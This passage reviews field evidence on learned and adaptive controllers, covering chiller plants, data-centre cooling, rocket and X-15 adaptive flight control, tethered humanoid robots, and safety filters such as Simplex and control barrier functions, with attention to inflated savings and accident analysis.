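*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. A learned agent ran two chiller plants, which chill the water used to cool a building's air, for about three months each. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

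Every five minutes, the agent switched some equipment on or off and chose targets, such as water temperatures and flow rates, for conventional controllers to reach. The software first generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met 59 fixed limits. Ten neural networks predicted the energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within bounds. The software discarded combinations likely to break a bound and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty where the networks disagreed. In 5% of cases, it tried one with less certain predictions to learn from it. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run.

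The building-management system could alter an unsafe command. It also returned the plant to Trane's conventional rules if the agent broke a limit by too much or found no permitted combination. Staff could switch the agent off at any time, and only a person could switch it back on. Luo and colleagues don't say how often any of this happened.

The agent used 9% less energy than Trane's rules on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. The agent and the rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The analysis left out the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Trane had retuned its rules before the trial, which made them a stronger baseline.

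The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, because there are few choices left to improve when every machine is running near its maximum. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so the savings might be smaller over a full year in a hot climate.

During development, the early networks predicted energy use from the weather and load and ignored the commands, which made them useless for choosing between commands. Their prediction scores did not reveal this fault, because Trane's rules had issued nearly the same commands day after day, so weather and load alone were enough to predict energy use well. The section on changing environments describes the same identification problem. The team found the fault by altering one command at a time in recorded data and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. They cut the number of measurements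 the networks used from 176 to 50 and trained only on days when the agent had been in control, which meant discarding about ten times as much data from the conventional rules.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still bases its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling on these trials, which it describes as two field experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

### Data centres

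Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from a neural network had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics objected to the lack of peer review and reproducibility. The kind of learning used in Google's later automatic system is also unclear. Luo and colleagues say their algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres, while *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count those data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source. The component was learned in either case, and the lack of a public comparison is a more important gap than the uncertainty about its type.

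*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial data centre in more detail. Its policy controlled the equipment more directly than Luo's agent did, setting the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit, which means 22 commands in a room with 11 units. The policy learned from historical records because letting an untrained controller experiment on working servers would be too risky. Over 2,000 hours of tests, it reportedly cut cooling energy by 14% to 21%. Cooling uses about 30% to 40% of a typical data centre's energy, so the saving for the whole site would be roughly 4% to 8%.

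Coordinating the fans could explain part of this. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at 80% speed move about as much air as one at 100% and one at 60%, but use 16% less power. Separate PID controllers can't coordinate fan speeds this way because each responds only to its own sensors. According to Zhan and colleagues, operators also tend to set conventional controllers cautiously to prevent overheating. A learned policy can save energy by using up that safety margin, but an operator could do the same by changing the settings by hand.

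The tests produced no violations of safety or operating limits. If violations occurred at random and at a constant rate, 2,000 hours without one would still be compatible with about 13 a year. Some of the researchers work for Global Data Solutions, and the team that built the system also measured its savings. An independent measurement would be stronger evidence, though neither fact makes the result wrong.

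A learned component may be harder to use over longer periods. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms. It cites a field study in which performance got worse as conditions changed, and warns that simplified assumptions about load inflate the savings in simulations.

### Process plants

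Neural networks have a longer history in factories that make chemicals, fuels and similar products, but the evidence here is much thinner. A reader commenting on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an online essay, claims most advanced process plants use predictive controllers with neural networks, and have since the mid-1990s. The networks estimate the state of the process or predict how it will respond to a command. The reader names no plants and gives no savings or failure rates, so the comment cannot establish how common these systems are or how well they work.

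Engineers limit the size, direction and speed of each change a learned component can make, and keep every command between an upper and a lower bound. For example, a network that helps to control the steam supply of a distillation column may be allowed to change it by at most 1% of its range per minute, and only between 40% and 60%. If the network has learned the reverse of steam's true effect on purity, the controller will move the steam supply the wrong way. At the maximum rate, the supply goes from 50% to one of the bounds in ten minutes and stays there. The product may be spoiled, but the column is safe if the engineers chose the bounds well.

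Bounds on the controller's commands give less protection when the network works as a sensor. If the network misestimates purity, the controller can hold the wrong estimate on target while every command stays well within bounds, and someone has to test a sample to discover the error.

### A rocket controller meant to do very little

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for the Artemis Moon missions, has an adaptive component that should barely act on a normal flight. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, summarise the aim as increasing robustness but doing no harm. In each axis, the component multiplies the baseline controller's command by a number k. In simplified form,

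(1/c) dk/dt = K_e y_e − K_s y_s − (k − 1).

Here y_e grows when the rocket departs from its reference model, and y_s grows when the steering commands contain fast oscillations. The constants K_e and K_s set how strongly k responds to each signal, and c sets how quickly. If both signals are zero, k returns to 1 and the baseline controller flies the rocket alone. If the rocket responds sluggishly and K_e y_e stays at 0.4, k settles at 1.4. If the structure vibrates instead and K_s y_s stays at 0.3, k falls to 0.7. Early versions kept k between 0.5 and 2 because the baseline design was already supposed to tolerate having its gain halved or doubled.

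The last term in the equation is leakage, the remedy for parameter drift described earlier, but here it pulls k towards 1, where engineers have analysed the rocket most thoroughly, rather than towards zero. The y_s term pushes the gain down when an oscillation starts, which nothing in the F-15's learning rule did. This idea goes back to the X-15 rocket plane, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*.

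VanZwieten and colleagues cite the 1995 loss of a Conestoga rocket as an example of what the component might prevent. Its engineers had the wrong frequency for one of the ways the rocket could bend. The control system and the bending reinforced each other in a limit cycle, which used up the hydraulic fluid that moved the nozzles, and the rocket went out of control. With a y_s term, the controller would have reduced its gain as the oscillation appeared. *Control of NASA's Space Launch System* (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019) likewise describes the component's purpose as widening the range of conditions in which NASA's rocket can fly safely.

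In simulations of expected conditions, the adaptation visibly changed only k. In other simulations, the component raised the gain margin by 5 decibels on average, so the loop could tolerate a gain error about 1.8 times as large. In 2013 an F/A-18 fighter imitated the rocket's motion on 95 test trajectories. In separate tests, the component suppressed a vibration of the aircraft's structure that engineers had deliberately made unstable.

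The rocket first flew in November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. k stayed within 10% of 1 for almost the whole ascent, except in yaw between 110 and 130 seconds after launch, when the two boosters were burning out and their thrust did not match. Engineers had expected this, and k stayed within the range they had simulated. The rocket rolled more than the simulations had predicted. Engineers attribute this to friction in the bearings that let the engines swivel, and the simulated rocket also rolled more once they added that friction.

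This is better evidence of no effect than most trials provide. Engineers normally need a second run with the component switched off, which is impossible here because nobody can repeat a launch in the same wind. However, k directly measures how much the component changed each command. A 10% change is less than 1 decibel, and the baseline should tolerate 6 decibels.

The flight did not test the component's benefit, because nothing went wrong that the component was meant to correct. Artemis II, which launched with four astronauts on 1 April 2026, has so far provided no evidence of the benefit either. NASA (2026) reported in its first assessment that the rocket met its objectives and delivered the spacecraft precisely, but gave no values for k. The baseline controller alone should also deliver the spacecraft precisely.

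### A saving that came largely from a cooler house

*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a nearly null result from testing two controllers in the same occupied house in Indiana for about a month each. One used reinforcement learning, and the other was a predictive controller whose model engineers had designed largely by hand. Both changed the thermostat setting of a heat pump. The existing controller held the house at a constant 21°C.

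| Measure | Existing | Learned | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| energy saved, same outdoor temperature | – | 22% | 20% |
| energy saved, same indoor–outdoor difference | – | 7.3% | 12.7% |
| people predicted to find the house uncomfortable | 7.6% | 14% | 9.3% |

The learned controller saved more energy partly because it kept the house cooler. On one cold day it set the thermostat to 19°C although the residents preferred 20°C. After correction for indoor temperature, the 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from −1% to about 15%, so the controller may have been no more efficient than the old thermostat. The old thermostat also didn't turn the heating down at night, so an ordinary timer might have achieved some of the same saving.

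While the learned controller was running, a value in its model of the house drifted until it implied that sunshine cooled the rooms, which is physically impossible. Feedback from the thermostat kept the house tolerable anyway. The researchers think the bad value may have made the controller less efficient, but they did not test this.

Failures in outside data services and measuring equipment interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. The comfort figures cover 552 hours, or 23 days. If the old thermostat ran for the remaining week, the saving over the full 30 days would be about 17% instead of 22%. Savings reported only for the hours when the component was working leave out this loss, which could be very large for a component that operators override most of the time.

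Before this trial, published field tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaled only 43 days.

### Why published savings tend to be too high

*Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers describing 206 tests in real buildings. Most of the papers concern predictive control, usually with a model fitted to data, and only 14 concern reinforcement learning. The reviewers judged that 71% of the papers used methods that could give unreliable estimates of savings.

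Some trials compare the new controller with a simulation of the old one. A building model can easily be wrong by 10% to 20%, as much as the saving it is supposed to measure. Researchers also have to adjust the model by hand, and may unconsciously favour settings that make the old controller look wasteful.

Other trials control only part of a building. If a controller lets one office cool down in winter, heat flows in from the offices next door, and their heating uses more energy. The trial records the energy saved in the first office but not the extra energy used next door. Tests on part of a commercial building reported average energy savings of 27%, compared with 13% for tests on whole buildings.

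Short trials can also overstate savings. If the walls are warm when a trial begins, a new controller can use less heat by letting them cool, but the building then needs extra heat after the trial ends. In homes, tests shorter than a week reported average cost savings of 57%, while longer tests reported 22%.

After removing tests with these problems, the reviewers had 53 left. The average energy saving, weighted toward longer tests, was 22% in homes and 15% in commercial buildings. Luo's trials had none of the three problems, and their savings of 9% and 13% are a little below the commercial average.

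Better methods cannot correct for unpublished results. Suppose 100 buildings try a controller that saves nothing, and changes in weather and use give each result a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About 16 buildings will appear to save more than 10%. If only those 16 publish, the average published saving will be about 15%. The true average saving in the review is unlikely to be zero, because long trials have smaller errors and some of the savings have a clear physical explanation. But the worst of the 53 remaining tests used only 0.4% more energy than its baseline, and one would expect a few clearer failures among so many different buildings.

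The review's tables suggest that some failures are hard to see because papers reported simulated savings alongside measured ones or in place of them. In the first field test of predictive control in a commercial building, in Iowa in 2005, measured savings were negligible, but the paper also reported simulated savings of 17% to 27%. A 45-day trial in an English office building and a five-day trial in a Swiss apartment gave simulated savings but no measured ones. By contrast, a 2024 trial in nine American houses published unfavorable results as well as favorable ones, ranging from 30% more energy to 91% less. Much of that range may be noise, since some of the tests lasted only two days.

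Khabbazi and colleagues point out that impressive results are easier to publish. A supplier also gains nothing by announcing that its product did no better than a well-tuned thermostat, and a building owner who switches off a disappointing controller has no reason to write a paper about it. Published trials often leave out the information a reader would need to recognise a null result. Only 9% of the papers gave confidence intervals for their savings, and only 13 of the 104 discussed the cost of installing and running the system. In one home, installing a predictive controller took 190 days of engineering work, 40 of which would have to be repeated for each further home. A controller that saves 5% of a household's heating bill could not cover the cost of that work, so the owner would see no net saving.

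No damage was reported in these trials either, but the limits on authority make that hard to interpret. The early networks in Luo's project ignored their own commands, yet 59 fixed limits, a set of safety checks and a conventional controller stood between them and the chillers. With that much protection, a poor network would mostly waste electricity. The lack of reported damage is therefore not evidence that an operator could safely remove some of the limits.

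## Accident reports

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller broke up while returning from an altitude of 81 kilometres, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. The aircraft sent measurements to the ground during the flight, so investigators could reconstruct the accident almost second by second.

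### A controller that worked at the edge of oscillation

Three X-15s flew between 1959 and 1968. Only the third, X-15-3, had the adaptive controller, which was called the MH-96. An X-15 flew from dense air to near vacuum and back within minutes, so the same movement of a control surface could have a large effect or almost none. The MH-96 tried to compensate by adjusting one gain each for pitch, roll and yaw. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as

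y = |filtered command| − threshold,

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which the loop would start to oscillate. A positive y lowered the gain and a negative y raised it. The gain therefore kept rising until the loop was just about to oscillate. The MH-96 was not a trained network, but it did change the loop during flight, using a signal that the loop itself produced.

The X-15's adaptive controller usually worked well. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports only two persistent failures in 65 flights. In the same report, a pilot describes X-15-3, which carried the adaptive controller, as "vastly superior" to the fixed-gain aircraft above the atmosphere and during re-entry. Pilots rated the two kinds of controller about the same in the other phases of flight.

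However, the rule could lower the gain when nothing was wrong. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some of the filtered frequencies. The lower gain was usually harmless, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at the lowest setting.

Large, slow signals made the rule raise the gain even though the loop was already oscillating. Suppose the electronics can pass signals only up to 10 units. A command of 5 with a ripple of 1 passes through intact, and the rule responds to the ripple by lowering the gain. A command of 12 with the same ripple varies between 11 and 13, so the output stays at 10 and the ripple disappears. The rule then raises the gain.

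Looseness in the mechanical linkages caused a similar problem during re-entry. The gain was at its maximum after flight through thin air, and it should have fallen as the control surfaces became effective again. But the slack absorbed small movements, so the oscillation that would have lowered the gain did not start until a larger disturbance took up the slack.

On two flights, NASA's engineers saw the aircraft briefly become uncontrollable in roll. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement. In the example in the 1971 report, a fairly modest pitch command started the problem.

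### From an electrical fault to the break-up

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timeline of the last flight.

| Seconds after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 60 | a motor in a wing-tip experiment begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 87 | Adams switches the main attitude display to a rarely used precision mode |
| 93 to 113 | a planned rocking of the wings exceeds the specified angles, and a slow drift in heading begins |
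| 139 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers have switched off |
| 178 | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets used for steering in thin air |
| 234 | Adams reports a spin |
| 263 | the spin ends and the aircraft is in an inverted dive |
| 270 | the MH-96 enters a limit cycle |
| 287 | the aircraft begins to break up |

The motor was an ordinary commercial product. According to NASA (2015), the experiment had flown at lower altitudes without incident, and engineers had assumed it would be safe at any altitude. In thinner air, a high-voltage part inside the motor began to arc.

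The electrical noise lowered the MH-96's gains, which would hardly have mattered in dense air. But the designers had also made the steering rockets depend on the average gain, so that they became available when it rose above 90% of its maximum and unavailable when it fell below 60%. This normally made sense, because a high gain meant that the control surfaces had little effect. With noise holding the gain down, the rockets were unavailable for most of the flight above the atmosphere, where the aircraft depended on them.

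No cockpit light indicated this. By coincidence, the rockets had just become available again each time Adams was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded as expected. When he switched to direct control, he apparently misread the display and turned the aircraft further from its path. Barshi and colleagues think he responded as if the display were in its normal mode, when it was in precision mode. By the time the aircraft had descended to about 73 kilometres, it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin. Ground controllers had twice told him in the preceding minute that the flight looked good.

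During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that would normally have lowered the gains, so all three rose to their maximum. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces were swinging back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. A full cycle at that speed takes about 1.5 seconds, so the surfaces had time for only about 11 cycles before the aircraft broke up.

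The surfaces' speed limit helped keep the oscillation going. In a 1.5-second cycle, a surface that moves at 26 degrees per second can move at most 10 degrees from its centre. If the controller commands a smooth swing of 13 degrees to each side, the surface reaches 10 degrees and lags the command by about 40 degrees of the cycle. Doubling the command leaves the movement at 10 degrees but increases the lag to about 67 degrees. A high gain therefore increased the delay without providing more control, as in the rate-limited X-29 and Gripen examples described earlier. Because the surfaces could not swing further, their oscillation stayed the same size while the aircraft descended into denser air and the loads grew.

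*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) reports that the accelerations incapacitated Adams and that either the break-up or the impact killed him. Barshi and colleagues conclude that he could probably have prevented the limit cycle by following the procedure and disengaging the MH-96 when he took direct control of the rockets.

### Two explanations

Dydek and colleagues treated the accident as a problem in adaptive control and simulated it in 2008. In the simulation, the right tail surface lost 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The aircraft then drifted in heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and entered a spin, and the adaptive gain oscillated. The simulation did not reproduce two recorded events, the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre and the recovery from the spin. The missing recovery is important because the real limit cycle began after it,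 in a different kind of motion.

The assumed loss of effectiveness is also hard to match with the flight record. Dydek and colleagues say that recorded flight data were unavailable, so they relied on radio transcripts. But in 1970, Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the aircraft's attitude, a tail actuator's position and the pitch gain. They describe lowered gains, and dampers that disengaged for about five seconds, but no lasting loss of one surface. A weak surface on one side can by itself make an aircraft drift, so the simulation could reproduce the drift even if the real cause was different.

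The simulation's description also doesn't mention the steering rockets, and the simulation replaces the pilot with a PID controller, which cannot misread a display. The simulated and real headings may therefore have drifted for different reasons.

Orr and colleagues used reconstructed flight data and analysis and simulation of the MH-96. They emphasise how the electrical, control and instrument failures affected Adams's decisions as well as the aircraft. In a related study, Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions appeared. The explanation based on these malfunctions is better supported because it accounts for the missing rocket control and the change in heading before the spin.

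Telemetry recorded what Adams did with the controls, but investigators had to infer what he thought the display meant. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original investigators considered vertigo a contributing factor because it seemed to explain why he had not noticed the drift. Barshi and colleagues, however, found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

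Both explanations include the MH-96 limit cycle, and they differ mainly over how the aircraft reached it. The flight combined several kinds of failure that call for different remedies:

- The low gain gave a false indication that the control surfaces were effective, much as a faulty sensor would. A separate measurement of air density could have corrected it.
- Adams's apparent misreading of the display was a human error that the display's design made more likely. A clear mode indicator might have prevented it.
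- The final oscillation was a loop instability. Thompson and Welsh say that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented this particular problem.

Thompson and Welsh partly blame adaptation, since the MH-96 was supposed to work despite practical imperfections of this kind. It functioned as designed, but its designers had not considered this combination of conditions.

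### Would a modern controller have saved the aircraft?

Dydek and colleagues also simulated a replacement for the MH-96. It adds an adaptive correction to a conventional baseline controller designed at ten points along the planned flight path. Integral action removes steady sideways errors. A limit on the adaptive parameters guards against the drift described in the section on components that keep learning.

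The new controller also handles actuator limits differently. If a surface is already at its limit, no change in the parameters can make it move further, so the remaining error is a misleading signal for learning. The controller estimates how much of the tracking error comes from the limit and learns only from the rest:

error used for learning = tracking error − error caused by the limit.

With the same 80% loss, the new controller completed the simulated mission almost as accurately as it did with a healthy aircraft. It often worked close to its limits, because the damaged surface could provide only as much control as a healthy one limited to 6 degrees of movement instead of the usual 30. It performed substantially better than the MH-96 for that fault, and it does not have to push the gain towards instability to find a suitable value.

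But the paper goes much further and claims that all 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller, "without a single exception". The published test covers one typical high-altitude mission, once with a healthy aircraft and once with the assumed fault. That is far too little to support a claim about the whole flight programme, and most of the flights did not use the MH-96.

Some of the paper's omissions involve things that went wrong in the accident. The paper limits how far the actuators can move but mentions no limit on how fast, although the aircraft's control surfaces were moving at their maximum speed throughout the fatal limit cycle. It also neglects sensor dynamics and does not simulate the electrical noise. A better controller for the tail surfaces would not have switched on the steering rockets or corrected Adams's reading of the display, so the aircraft might still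 have entered the atmosphere sideways at about five times the speed of sound.

The stability proof behind the design, in Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky's *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, guarantees only that the loop's signals stay bounded, and only if the commands vary slowly enough. The commands of a pilot fighting a spin may change too quickly. Even bounded motion can break an airframe. The X-15 broke up at about 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and a guarantee of some finite bound does not rule out such loads.

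The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is worded more carefully. Its abstract describes how the interaction between aircraft and controller "might have led to the instability and resulting crash".

Jeb Orr, one of the later investigators, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the limit cycle. His team used describing functions, an older method that replaces a nonlinear part with a gain and a lag that depend on the size of the oscillation. The calculation of the tail surface's lag above is a simple example. It shows that large demands are dangerous, whereas a simulation would reveal this only if someone included the surface's speed limit and tried a large enough disturbance.

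### Humanoid robots on tethers

Two videos from 2025 show humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree thrashing while hanging from supports. The evidence is much weaker than for the X-15 because it consists mainly of short clips and press reports, without published records of the robots' commands or joint movements.

In the first video, which circulated in May, an H1 robot flails beside two people. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that this happened in an unidentified Chinese factory, that the engineers dodged the blows and switched the robot off, and that no one was injured. The H1 weighs 47 kilograms, and its strongest joints can produce 360 newton-metres of torque. This torque corresponds to a force of 720 newtons half a metre from the joint, more than one and a half times the robot's weight.

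The cause is unconfirmed. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* reports a YouTube channel's suggestion that a tether attached to the robot's head made its balance system respond as if the robot were falling. It adds that the handlers may instead have run a program that did not work as expected, and that Unitree had confirmed neither explanation. Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presents the tether explanation as fact and attributes it to unnamed experts. heise online says a coding error is the probable cause.

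OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the malfunction to badly tuned balancing algorithms. None of these reports cites measurements from the robot, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate confirmations.

In the second video, which appeared on 19 July, a robot belonging to the robot-combat company REK hangs from a crane and thrashes until the crane falls over. Ngo (2025), in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*, identifies the robot as an H1, but the technology site Futurism thinks it was a G1, another Unitree model. The robot's handler, Cix Liv, said the team had run "a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground", and called this human error. Liv was there and the explanation is plausible, but nobody has independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a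 publicity stunt.

In Liv's account, a person caused a distribution shift by starting the policy in the wrong situation. *Embrace Contacts* (Zhuang and Zhao, 2025) notes that earlier humanoid research generally assumed that only the hands and feet touch the surroundings. A robot hanging from a tether has lost the contact its balance depends on, and the tether pulls on it in a way that such research does not account for.

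The example loop from the theory sections shows why this could lead to thrashing. Let x be the tilt of the robot's body, and suppose the controller uses the same rule, u = −0.7x, whatever the robot is hanging from or standing on.

| Hypothetical situation | Next tilt | Tilt, step by step |
|---|---|---|
| feet on the ground | 1.2x + u | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 |
| tether holds the tilt, commands have no effect | x | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
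| commands have three times the effect | x + 3u | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 |
| commands have the reverse effect | x − u | 1, 1.7, 2.89, 4.91 |

On the ground, the robot would fall without control, but the controller halves the tilt at each time step. If the tether holds the tilt constant, this simple controller repeats the same command. A controller with integral action would keep increasing the command. A policy trained to recover by taking a quick step might keep stepping, because no step removes the tilt.

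The third row produces a growing oscillation. This could happen because a leg on the ground has to move the whole robot, while a free leg moves mainly itself and so responds much faster to the same torque. In the fourth row, the correction makes the tilt worse, which could happen if swinging a free leg forward turned the body backward. The motors' limits would eventually stop the growth, leaving large, repeated movements.

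A viewer cannot tell from a video which of these explanations is correct, or whether a program simply commanded wild movements. Engineers could test the tether explanation by running the same policy on a securely restrained robot, with and without the tether and with its feet on and off the ground. During each run, they would record the commands, body tilt and forces on the feet.

A third incident may not have involved instability. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) reports that a G1 kicked an engineer in December 2025 during a test in which it imitated human movements. The entry describes the kick as incorrect but does not establish what went wrong. If the robot was accurately copying a kick, the loop was following its target, and the mistake was giving it that target with a person within reach. If it kicked when the person it was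 copying did not, the fault could be in how it perceived the movement or how it controlled its leg. Better balance control would help in only some of these cases.

### One loss in 65 flights

The X-15 accident proves that an adaptive rule can hold a gain too high during an oscillation the rule was designed to suppress. It gives only a rough idea of how often that happens, because one loss in 65 flights is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 12. An average flight lasted about 12 minutes after launch, so the MH-96's entire record is roughly 13 hours.

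Comparing X-15-3 with the other two X-15s does not show whether its MH-96 controller made a fatal accident more likely. The three aircraft made 199 flights and had one fatal accident. If that accident had been equally likely on every flight, the chance of it happening on X-15-3 would still have been one in three. X-15-3 also had a different cockpit display, so even a clear difference in accident rates could not be attributed to the controller alone.

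Reliability figures can also miss this kind of accident. NASA's 1971 report estimated an average of 200 hours between failures for the MH-96, compared with 100 for the fixed-gain system. Those figures count equipment that stops working, but the gain rule was working as designed when it helped to destroy the aircraft on its last flight.

Nobody has published how many hours similar robots ran on tethers without thrashing. The number of incidents is also uncertain because, according to heise online, malfunctions during development do not normally become public. The videos that spread are probably the most dramatic ones, and a robot that quietly failed to balance would attract little attention even if that happened every day.

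## Backup controllers, safety filters and certification

The X-15's pilot could switch off the adaptive controller, but he first had to recognise that it was causing trouble. Engineers now build devices that automatically limit or replace a learned component's commands, many times a second. The simplest needs almost no knowledge of the plant, while others depend on a model that predicts the plant's motion.

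### Fixed limits on authority

A fixed limit caps every command at a set size. In the θ example, a learned correction of at most 0.1 can move the plant by at most 0.2, whatever the network's weights are. Limiting the command is more direct than limiting the weights, as NASA did on the NF-15B, because small weights can still turn large inputs into a large output.

The guarantee holds only if the baseline controller can cope with the worst command the limit allows. Suppose a conventional controller has to stop a car before a wall. A car travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it at b = 5 m/s², needs v²/(2b), or 40 metres, to stop. If a learned component can weaken the braking by up to 0.5 m/s², the car may need 44.4 metres, so the controller has to brake 4.4 metres earlier.

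Fixed limits work badly when the learned component drives the car alone. Full throttle is harmless a kilometre from the wall but not at 40 metres, and a limit tight enough for 40 metres would make the car useless everywhere else. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note that limits and conventional replacements are applicable to more kinds of AI system than other control theory methods, but they restrict what the AI can do. The AI loses less capability if the restriction depends on the plant's state.

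### Handing over to a backup controller

The Simplex architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple verified backup, and a monitor that switches control of the plant between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally designed for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while they were running. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not do the same job as the learned controller. For example, a delivery robot's backup might only be able to stop the robot.

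In the wall example, the backup applies the brakes fully. Every Δt = 0.1 seconds, the monitor decides whether the learned controller can have another 0.1 seconds. It assumes the worst, which is that the car accelerates at its maximum of a = 2 m/s², and requires a distance to the wall of at least

vΔt + ½a(Δt)² + (v + aΔt)²/2b.

At 20 m/s this is 42.8 metres. Every row of the table except the last assumes that braking starts as soon as the monitor triggers it.

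| Fault | Distance when braking starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 42.8 m | stops 2.8 m short of the wall |
| brakes 20% weaker than assumed | 42.8 m | hits the wall at 27 km/h |
| speedometer reads 5% low | 38.8 m | hits the wall at 13 km/h |
| handover takes 0.3 s longer than assumed | 36.8 m | hits the wall at 20 km/h |

The guarantee therefore depends on an accurate model of the brakes, reliable sensing and a prompt handover. Engineers can allow for faults in all three at once, but the backup then has to take control 68 metres from the wall when the speedometer reads 20 m/s.

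Most plants have no such simple formula. If the computer is fast enough, a monitor can instead use real-time reachability, which calculates bounds on the states the plant could reach in the next few moments. Either way, engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

The monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the learned controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) allows the switch once the plant is safe and stable. Keeping the backup in control for a minimum time, called a dwell time, prevents the kind of rapid switching that destabilised the loop with controllers A and B.

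### Control barrier functions

Simplex removes all of the learned component's authority at once, whereas a control barrier function can reduce it gradually. The designer chooses a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number. The safety margin h can then shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. At each moment, a safety filter applies the command closest to the learned one that satisfies this inequality.

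For the wall, the obvious choice is the distance d. But d changes at the rate −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter would have no command to adjust. Subtracting the stopping distance solves this. With h = d − v²/2b, the inequality becomes

a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

For a car at 20 m/s and α = 0.5, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
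| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter does not change the commands of a learned driver that already brakes hard enough. The value of α determines how early the filter acts. With α = 2, the car could hold 20 m/s until it was 50 metres from the wall, and with α = 0.1, it would have to start slowing at 240 metres.

In this example, the filter always has at least one command to choose because full braking satisfies the inequality in every safe state. That is true only because h contains the correct braking power. For a plant with many state variables and limited actuators, finding a suitable h can be the hardest part of the design. Gao and colleagues list further conditions for safety filters in general, including fresh state estimates with justified error bounds and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

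### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter predicts the state that each proposed command would lead to, then searches for a safe continuation, which is a sequence of further commands that keeps the plant within its limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. If the search succeeds, the filter applies the proposed command and stores the sequence. If not, it looks for the nearest command that has a safe continuation. If that search also fails, the filter can carry out the sequence it stored one step earlier. If the model is exact and the first search succeeds, the filter always has a stored sequence to follow.

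The condition on the final state is essential. Suppose the filter checks only that the car does not hit the wall within the next two seconds. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, two seconds of full braking bring the car exactly to the wall, so the filter finds no violation, even though the car is still moving at 10 m/s. If every plan had to end with h ≥ 0, the filter would have started braking at least 40 metres from the wall.

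### Violations with and without a filter

Filters have prevented many collisions in tests with deliberately poor policies. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a filter on an undertrained driving policy in four traffic scenarios, with five 30-second runs in each. The policy alone averaged 28.6, 26.2, 11.0 and 7.0 collisions in the four scenarios, and with the filter there were none. The effect is large, but 20 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision in up to 14% of runs.

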